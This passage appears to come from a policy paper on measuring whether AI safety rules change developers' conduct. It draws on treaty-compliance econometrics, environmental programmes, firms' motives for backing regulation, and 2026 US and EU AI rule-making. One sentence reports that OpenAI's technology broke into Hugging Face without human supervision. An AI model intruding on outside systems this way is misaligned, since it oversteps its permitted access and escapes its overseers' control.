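The most useful comparisons in Simmons and Hopkins's reply change one modelling decision at a time. Von Stein had attributed the drop from Simmons's estimate to selection bias, but she had also made several other changes. Replacing the logit model with a similar probit model reduced the estimated effect from 26 to 22 points for countries one year past their last restriction. The method of accounting for time since the last restriction mattered more. When Simmons and Hopkins used von Stein's method in a model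 with no correction for hidden motives, the effect was 12.4 points, almost the same as the 12.9 they obtained from her full model.

They then turned off the correction by setting both correlations to zero, and kept all of von Stein's other choices. In the first year since a country's last restriction, the estimated effect was .137 without the correction and .098 with it. In the second year, it was .164 without and .129 with. (The .129 is von Stein's 13 points; the two articles number the years differently.) Correcting for hidden selection therefore removed between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the estimate, far less than the fall from 27 to 13 points suggests.

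This comparison uses the estimator that Simmons and Hopkins had just rejected, so it cannot measure the true amount of selection bias. It does show that von Stein's own model gave a less dramatic result than she reported. But her finding that the estimated effect was only about two points or less from the third year on holds with or without the correction. The effect's rapid disappearance thus resulted from other modelling choices and had little to do with hidden motives.

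Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year. Few of the 1,634 possible comparison periods were useful, because the countries in them were much less likely to sign. Based on their measured characteristics, the average estimated probability of signing was 43 per cent for the signatories and only 2 per cent for the comparison cases.

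They also tried to measure political will, which von Stein had called unobservable. They reasoned that a government with the will to open its economy should show it in other ways, so they matched countries on their openness to foreign capital and on membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. They required an exact match on how often each country had restricted payments during the previous four years. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data.

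In the matched data, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and 24.2 points in the year after. The second estimate is close to Simmons's original peak, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points. The steep fall before signature also nearly disappeared. In the first matched dataset, signatories' rate of restriction fell from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years, compared with von Stein's fall from 70 to 31 per cent.

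These figures are compatible with von Stein's because they describe different countries. Matching discarded around a third of the signatories, probably including many that had liberalised early and had no comparable non-signatory. Most of the rest were still restricting payments a year before they signed. The estimate of 24.2 points therefore applies to countries where the treaty could still change a lot.

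In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins argued that early compliance could be part of the treaty's effect, but they excluded any such effect from their estimate by pairing countries with the same record before signature. A country that liberalised in order to sign would be matched with one that had liberalised for another reason, and only what happened after signature would count. Matching also assumes that no important hidden differences remain between the paired countries, as they acknowledged.

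### Later re-analyses

A change of government is another test of whether a treaty constrains. If a country complies only because its leaders favour open payments, compliance should collapse when leaders with different views take over. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) used matching and found that shifts in the executive from right to left weakened the constraining effect of Article VIII but did not eliminate it. The remaining effect is better evidence of constraint than compliance under the government that signed, although a change of party is only a rough measure of a change in what leaders want.

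In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) returned to estimating signing and restriction together. They dropped the assumption that the unmeasured factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, tried many combinations of distributions, and kept the one that best fitted the data. In simulations that included a hidden common cause, matching missed the true effect by 41 to 145 per cent, while their flexible models missed it by no more than 7 per cent. The simulations are strong evidence against relying on matching when hidden causes exist, but they don't show how important such causes were for Article VIII.

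Using the flexible model on the IMF data, Braumoeller and colleagues estimated an average effect of 5.9 points for signatories. The effect was about 10 points just after signature and stayed between 5 and 10 for a decade, so it was smaller than Simmons's estimate but lasted much longer. They estimated that signing would have changed non-signatories' conduct by 10.5 points. They took this difference as evidence of screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. They concluded that Simmons was right about constraint and von Stein about screening.

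That verdict gives both sides a little too much credit. The correction for hidden causes hardly changed the estimated effect for signatories, which was 5.7 points without it. The hidden correlation among signatories was also positive, the opposite of what von Stein had found. The model supports her general claim that signatories and non-signatories differ, but not her account of how hidden motives affected the signatories.

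| Source of estimate | What it adjusts for | Estimated reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Nothing | 50 points |
| Simmons | Measured economic conditions and time since last restriction | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| Von Stein | Measured conditions and hidden motives, under strong assumptions | 13 points in the first year of liberalisation, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Measured conditions and earlier restrictions, through matching | 24.2 points in the year after signature |
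| Braumoeller and colleagues | Measured conditions and hidden motives, under weaker assumptions | 5.9 points on average for signatories, lasting about a decade |

The estimates cover somewhat different countries and years, so we should not read too much into their exact ranking. But all the adjusted estimates are about half of the raw gap or less, and all of them show at least some constraint. The participants still disagree about how large the constraint is and how long it lasts. No one has established how much of the liberalisation before signature happened because countries expected to sign. Depending on the answer, the treaty's total effect could be much larger than any of these estimates.

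### Two environmental programmes

Article VIII had a fixed text that countries could accept or decline. Responsible Care is closer to the AI case because the industry wrote the rules itself. The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted the programme in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to subscribe to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but in its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for failing to meet them.

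King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, judged the programme by its members' toxic releases. They could do this because American law required large plants to report these releases, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. They found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to opportunism, because firms could enjoy the programme's reputation without doing the work. Selection could also explain the gap, if firms with poor records were the keenest to join.

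The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme gives a clearer example of a baseline problem. In 1991 the agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals voluntarily. Its targets were reductions of 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, both measured from 1988 levels. Companies reached the final target a year early.

The baseline year came three years before the programme, so any cuts companies made in between counted towards its success. A company that released 100 tonnes in 1988 and was already cutting 10 tonnes a year would be down to 60 tonnes in 1992 and 50 in 1993, so it would meet both targets without changing its plans.

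Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and, after correcting for the fact that participants chose to join, found that participation significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, examined a longer period and accounted for the existing trend in releases. They attributed the decline to that trend, not to the programme. Correcting for who joins is therefore not enough if the companies that join were already improving faster.

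### What carries over to AI developers

The treaty case most resembles AI rules in its order of events. The Fund encouraged countries to liberalise first and then to promise to stay open, much as governments wrote AI rules around safety policies that some developers had already published.

AI companies also have a counterpart to von Stein's hidden political will, which is how much their leaders care about catastrophic risk. A developer whose leaders care more will probably write a more careful safety framework, and it may also be readier to sign a code. An evaluator can record the company's size, revenue and computing power but cannot directly measure its leaders' concern. Following Simmons and Hopkins's suggestion, the evaluator could look for traces of that concern in related conduct. For example, a company's spending on safety research before anyone proposed a rule would be a better sign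 of its convictions than its statements in support of the rule.

The treaty evidence is less helpful on the wording of the rules. Countries that signed Article VIII in the 1990s could not change its text to fit their own policies, so the dispute is only about who signed and when. Even a perfect correction for membership would not account for developers' influence over what the AI rules require.

The evidence on outcomes is weaker for AI too. The IMF published annual information on the payment policies of signatories and non-signatories, and American chemical plants were already reporting their releases before 33/50 began. Researchers could therefore see what participants did before they joined and what non-participants did over the same period. There is no comparable record of what AI developers did before the first pledges.

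Sample size is the biggest difference. The Article VIII studies had 3,100 yearly observations, yet their estimates of the effect still differed, at 6 and 24 points. Simmons and Hopkins had more than 40 matched signatories, but their confidence interval was almost 40 points wide. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so a three-equation selection model would have more unknowns than the data could determine, and a company would often have no suitable match.

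With so few developers, even assigning them to a code by lottery would give only limited evidence of its effect. Suppose that six developers exist and a lottery places three of them under a code. A year later, those three meet some requirement and the other three do not. This is the strongest possible result in favour of the code. But if the code did nothing and exactly three of the six would have met the requirement anyway, the lottery would still pick those three one time in twenty. Real developers decide for themselves whether to sign, so the evidence from an actual code would be weaker.

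Waiting for more years of data would help less than one might expect. In the IMF data, a country's recent restrictions were a very strong predictor of its current ones, and a developer's safety framework will likewise tend to resemble the previous year's. Ten annual observations of six companies therefore provide much less information than observations of sixty separate companies. Counting many requirements for each developer has the same weakness, because the same managers and lawyers decide how to meet them all.

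With so few companies, an evaluator has to study each one closely. Simmons and Hopkins recommended this even for their much larger sample, suggesting that researchers use detailed knowledge of each matched pair to look for differences the statistics had missed. Von Stein advised researchers who use case studies to examine a state's conduct long before it signed as well as afterwards, and to find out why it signed.

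## Why developers support rules, and how their support shapes the content

A company's reason for supporting a rule is a clue to what it would have done without the rule. If it supports a safety law because it already complies and wants its competitors to bear the same cost, the law probably won't change its own conduct. If it supports a mild law to prevent a severe one, it may have changed its conduct before the law passed. Economists have described several of these motives, mostly in work on competition and pollution.

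### Five motives

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more. Suppose a standard adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2. If the large firm's sales hold steady, it earns an extra $1 per unit, even if no rival goes out of business. A developer with this motive should want duties that have a high fixed cost, such as a permanent compliance team, and that also cover small companies. An evaluator who studies only the large firms that backed the rule will underestimate its effect, because most of the change happens at their competitors. If some of those competitors close, the compliance rate among the survivors will make the rule look more successful than it was.

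A company may also restrain itself to prevent a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), supporters of a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. If polluters clean up just enough beforehand, the law would add too little to justify the campaign. The paper also found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led American firms to cut their toxic releases. AI developers with this motive would be expected to make early pledges and support a modest statute that displaces stricter ones. An evaluator who compares conduct before and after the law will count the early improvement as baseline practice and understate what government pressure achieved.

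*A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) gives a nearly opposite reason for doing more than the law requires. In the model, the government doesn't know how expensive a higher standard would be. A company that can meet it cheaply does so voluntarily, and the government concludes that the standard is affordable and imposes it on everyone, including rivals with higher costs. The resulting rule should resemble the company's own practice and exceed what its rivals do. But the company adopted the practice to obtain the rule and would have done less with no rule in prospect, so a before-and-after comparison understates the rule's effect on the company and misses the reason for it.

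When a developer does more than it is obliged to, outsiders can't tell whether it hopes for a stricter law or fears one. Its later requests to legislators are better evidence of which it is.

Some developers may support a rule because they want to keep up an expensive practice, which is the reason Anthropic gave for supporting SB 53. A company that spends months testing a model before release can lose customers to one that skips the tests, so each is tempted to cheat, as Downs and colleagues described in tariff agreements. If this is their motive, the rule should be close to the supporter's current practice and include some way of checking on competitors. Such a rule prevents *backsliding*, in which a company drops or weakens a practice it once followed voluntarily. A before-and-after comparison would miss that benefit.

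Finally, a government that wants to regulate model testing has to learn how it works, and many of the experts work for developers. A company may share its knowledge to gain influence, to serve the public, or to avoid a badly written rule. The resulting text will probably use developers' terms, leave technical detail to company documents, and require practices that developers have already tried. Compliance will then be high from the start and will overstate the rule's effect.

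### Capture and expertise

Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that people in AI policy usually use “regulatory capture” in Stigler's sense, in which established companies support stringent rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. The paper's own definition is broader and requires both that industry influenced policymakers and that the resulting policy goes against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a law that serves the public interest does not count as capture.

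Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed interviewees a table of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and information management in 9.

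Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, the reverse of Stigler's prediction. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers weren't yet a goal because developers had not commercialised their products, and another thought them irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason has become less convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares by September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Still, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with the sceptics that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

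In the interviews, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want regulation to require what they already do, which would spare them new spending while forcing "competitors . . . to be operating at that level." Another expert said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues added that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

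The study shows what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. It counts how many interviews each channel of influence came up in, but doesn't measure how much the channel changed any text. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, used news articles rather than interviews and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a reasonable source for companies' tactics, but it can't establish what a law would have required without them.

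The case for involving developers starts with regulators' limited expertise and information. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed in *From Principles to Rules* that frontier risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The chapter therefore recommends that governments begin with broad principles, closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build their own expertise so that the rules can become more specific over time.

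Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about the large technology companies that supply lawmakers with expertise. The close oversight is therefore essential to the proposal, which does not depend on trusting the companies. A broad principle can require more than a company already does if a regulator can reject a weak safety framework, but without that power the company sets its own standard.

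The evaluation problem would remain even if everyone involved were honest. Suppose developers have tried six of ten possible safety practices. When legislators ask which ones work, the developers' engineers can truthfully vouch only for those six. Nobody knows what the other four would cost or whether they would help, so careful drafters leave them out.

Suppose that developer A already follows all six of the law's requirements, B follows five and C follows three. Across the three companies, 14 of 18 requirements, or 78 per cent, are already met before anyone votes. The law changes A the least, and A taught the drafters the most. The law may still be the best one available given what anyone knew.

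Whether a rule is captured is therefore a separate question from whether its effect is hard to measure. A licence meant only to keep newcomers out would be a clear case of capture, but its effect might be easy to see because no company would have held one before. A law written in good faith that copied good practice would be much harder to evaluate.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass binding national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. Lehane's call came after OpenAI's technology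 had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, without human supervision.

Critics close to the White House argue that such rules would protect the leading companies and raise costs for smaller ones, NDTV reports. The proposal is poor evidence for that charge. Lehane wanted the requirements to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety law to restrict open models, which compete with OpenAI's products on cost. A company trying to burden small competitors would probably ask for the opposite. The proposal doesn't rule out that OpenAI hopes to burden another frontier developer, or a startup that grows large enough to be covered.

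The forestalling motive fits OpenAI's earlier strategy better. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described the aim as state safety laws that the industry can tolerate. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) listed what states should copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements.

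A federal law could also remove stricter state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft federal package would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to one sponsor's office, the package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

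But OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, the only one of the three with a compulsory audit. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. In September, OpenAI went further and backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, the federal safety bill. This was the company's first support for a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting. OpenAI had no need to support the strictest state law if it wanted only the weakest law that would satisfy the public.

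Lehane's proposal best fits the motive of protecting a practice the company already pays for. He wrote that the law should require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. In the same post, he said OpenAI had introduced universal monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, the model it had released the week before. If his description is accurate, OpenAI would comply with the proposed requirement from the day it took effect.

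The monitoring was also new, so the choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for Anthropic's framework under SB 53. If Congress enacts the requirement in 2027, an evaluator will find no change at OpenAI since September 2026 but a large one since 2025. Denicolò's account also fits, since universal monitoring would show legislators that such monitoring is feasible. To tell which of the two motives applied, an evaluator would need to know whether OpenAI would have kept paying for the monitoring if it had expected no law.

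The post also illustrates how a developer's expertise can shape a rule. OpenAI is developing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, and Lehane hoped that it would inform federal reporting requirements. If Congress uses the framework, OpenAI will find the resulting duty easy to meet, even if Congress chose it on its merits.

### California's two laws on auditors

Lehane's post endorsed four California bills. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from then on. AB 1405's author said the state cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework",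 according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

OpenAI's endorsement is weaker evidence about its motives than it first appears. The legislature had already passed the bills, so the endorsement could not have changed their wording. The burdens in these accounts also fall mainly on auditors and a state agency. Lehane said OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, and that California could meanwhile help build a system to carry them out.

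The other two bills are similar in this respect. AB 1864 imposes screening duties on manufacturers of synthetic DNA and of the equipment used to make it. SB 1119 does regulate chatbots for young people, but Lehane presented it as building on safeguards that OpenAI already offered. OpenAI had also proposed its own rules. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes a ballot initiative on companion chatbots that the company released the previous December.

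Diario Libre reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, favour compulsory audits. Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in outside evaluators before OpenAI's chief executive made the same promise. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises, they will already be working with evaluators when any audit law takes effect, whatever their motives for supporting it.

The two laws may do more to improve measurement than to change developers' conduct. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Better auditors would therefore give evaluators more reliable compliance rates. But evaluators still would not know what companies would have done without the rules unless auditors also recorded when each practice began and why.

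Their independence matters for the same reason. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes a system of licensed private regulators, acknowledges that these regulators might help the AI companies that buy their services cheat on the government's goals. With so few frontier developers, an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its business. AB 1405's independence rules are meant to address this, but the register may not exist until a year after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

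### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary one-page accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its subject as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

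Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message as "police yourselves". Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing.

The forestalling theory predicts roughly this kind of public promise, made with no legal penalty when binding rules are becoming more likely. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, and the FRONTIER Act was before Congress. The theory fits less well with the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A company determined to prevent legislation would have little reason to suggest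 it, although the wording doesn't commit anyone to anything.

The other motives explain less. The accord puts no burden on competitors that stayed out, and it offers little protection against a signatory that quietly stops complying. Signing it isn't a convincing signal of low costs either. Denicolò's mechanism works through conduct that a high-cost company would find too expensive to imitate, and any company can sign the accord. Audits that the companies pay for would be better evidence. The regular meetings do let developers supply expertise directly, and if a legislature later adopts the standards they agree on, the regulated companies will have written the first draft of those rules.

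For an evaluator, the most useful sentence is the signatories' promise to carry out the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies". In effect, they claim to be always-compliers. The promise doesn't prove that they are, but it gives researchers a specific claim to check.

The accord also makes it harder to evaluate Illinois's audit requirement, whose effect would otherwise have been fairly easy to isolate. Six companies have now promised external audits about fifteen months before that requirement begins. They may have done so because they expected the Illinois law, because of the summer's incidents, or because they had planned the audits anyway.

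Comparing the signatories with companies that didn't sign would not settle the matter. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Anthropic had named Microsoft the year before as a company with a safety approach similar to its own, so Microsoft's decision not to sign does not show that its practice was weaker.

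### What developers resisted

A company has little reason to fight a requirement that it already meets and can easily document, so opposition to a provision is some evidence that it would have changed the company's conduct. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry efforts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for advanced models. Two others cited Mistral, a French developer whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. These efforts suggest that the companies expected the Act to burden them.

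A developer may oppose a rule even if it would not have to change its safety practices. It may test its models thoroughly and still oppose a duty to publish the results, because publication exposes it to lawsuits or reveals secrets to competitors. It may also object to who makes the rule. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. This objection is almost no evidence of how the association's members behave. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 when it asked California to treat developers that signed the EU code as compliant with the state's rules, PYMNTS reported.

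In July 2026, OpenAI's Lehane argued that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because he thought federal experts could do both better. He supported audits, incident reports and published frameworks, so the disagreement was over who should have the power to examine a model closely. A state review that could delay a release might change OpenAI's conduct far more than another published document would, but Lehane's argument about federal expertise was a reason to oppose state review regardless of how much testing it required.

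An objection is also evidence only about the time when the company made it. NDTV reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four California bills it endorsed in September. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may be the whole explanation, but the company's practices could also have caught up with the bills, or it could have decided that some regulation was now inevitable. If its practices caught up, its earlier opposition is a better guide to the baseline than its later support.

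## Drafting and signing the EU code of practice

*Providers*, the EU's term for companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, helped draft the EU code of practice, and each then chose whether to sign it. An evaluator who finds that signatories follow the code therefore has to ask how demanding the final text was and which companies were willing to accept it.

### How the code relates to the AI Act

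The AI Act binds every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code. Each provider must document its model, share information with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some of the most advanced models are classed as posing *systemic risk*, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must also evaluate them, test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which summarises these duties, adds that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk rules.

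The code describes measures providers can take to show that they meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

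According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign the code must show compliance by other means. But Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), the experts who drafted the code, wrote in the preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

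The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published a first draft in November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July.

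Providers attended the general meetings and had separate workshops with the chairs. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before a draft existed. The Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code.

The chairs openly drew on existing practice. In both the second and third drafts, they listed their sources as including "industry best practice, and the expertise and experience of providers", along with research and international approaches. The Commission describes the final safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", which implies that some developers already followed them. Much of the chapter therefore probably codified what the leading developers were doing. It could still be a heavy burden for a provider that had never followed those practices.

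### What changed between the drafts

The clearest match between a request and a later change concerns discrimination. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which providers would have to identify and reduce, and a weaker category of additional risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the weaker category. The chairs moved it in the third draft, so providers would have to check for it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

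This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because the companies had requested this change. But it doesn't show why the chairs made the change. They had hundreds of other responses to the second draft, some of which may have asked for the same thing. Part of the companies' case was that the code went beyond the Act, and the chairs said the Act had been their main guide to what belonged in the code. They could have found that argument convincing whoever made it. To establish influence, a researcher would need a record of the chairs' reasons.

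An evaluator of the code does not need to settle who persuaded the chairs. If some providers were not already testing for discrimination, the third draft was less demanding than the second on this point.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made external assessment the sixteenth of its 21 commitments. A member of a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though far less strongly than the copyright rules. Even so, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that providers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. She described this as an obligation under the Act, which would also bind companies that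 refused the code.

The chairs also dropped the key performance indicators, which would have helped evaluators. The second draft had three levels: broad commitments, more specific measures, and indicators for tracking the measures. In the chairs' example, a provider whose model turned out to have a certain dangerous capability would have to adopt certain protections, and indicators would track those protections. The chairs expected to develop the indicators further for the final version, but the third draft had none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any later. They said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

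Nothing in Corporate Europe Observatory's account suggests that providers asked for this change, and the chairs were trying to simplify the text. Still, the change affects any later compliance rate, because without a numerical indicator to check, reviewers have to judge whether a provider's measures are adequate, and they may disagree.

The number of commitments is a poor guide to how demanding each draft was. Commitments that applied only to providers of models with systemic risk fell from nineteen in the second draft to sixteen in the third, but the chairs were also streamlining the structure, so a shorter list could contain the same duties.

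Some provisions stayed close to what developers already did. The first systemic-risk commitment in the third draft was to adopt and follow a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the provider will assess risks and keep them at acceptable levels. Anthropic had published such a policy in 2023. As under SB 53, the provider writes much of the standard it must meet, and under the draft it would also decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

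Other provisions have a source outside the AI industry. Commitment 14 of the second draft, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, became Commitment 8 of the final code. It requires a provider to divide the work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. AI companies may not have been organised this way before, so the commitment is a good place to look for an effect of the code. An evaluator could compare a company's internal structure in 2024 with its structure after signing.

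Even here, compliance is hard to judge. The Commission published that analysis fifteen months after the code because providers needed guidance on what the commitment meant, especially on how to assign the four roles. A provider could have followed one reasonable interpretation in 2025 and found in 2026 that the recommended one was different.

### Two readings of the process

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that providers had privileged access. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of the reported list, were invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access, and insiders said that they never received the minutes they had been promised. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves; they submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on which ones they wanted the AI Office to answer. Civil society groups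 got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible.

The investigation also found that consultants hired to support the AI Office had business ties to providers. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. Insiders said the consultants helped summarise written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

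Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had met separately with a few leading American companies and shown only them the latest version of the text. Their article is an opinion piece, but Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year. If they are right, the period after March matters most for judging the companies' influence, and the published drafts don't cover it.

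The Commission rejected the criticism. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to contribute through the same channels. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statement that the provider workshops took place in addition to the general meetings.

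A better defence of the workshops is that providers have to apply the code, and drafters need to know whether a measure would work inside a company. Providers were also a small minority of the nearly 400 organisations involved. If fifteen companies were nearly half of those invited, the total was a little over thirty, or roughly 8 per cent. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested to Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

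The number of participants is weak evidence for or against company influence, though. Thirty companies that meet the chairs in a small workshop can have more influence than hundreds of organisations that vote on questions. It is well established that the companies had extra access, but not how much that access changed the text.

When the final code appeared, Virkkunen presented the companies' involvement as a reason to sign it. In a statement that Andrews quotes, she called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and said that it suited their needs. She was addressing providers, though "AI stakeholders" is a wider group. Her description closely fits endogenous adoption, because companies were more likely to accept a text that suited them.

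Regardless of the providers' lobbying skill, the drafters also had a reason to accommodate them, because a voluntary code is of little use if no major company signs it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the officials would therefore concede enough to secure signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to judge the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, and that this let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign.

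### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company called Accexible was on the Commission's page in April 2026 but no longer there in September. Any comparison of signatories with other providers should therefore give the date of the list it uses.

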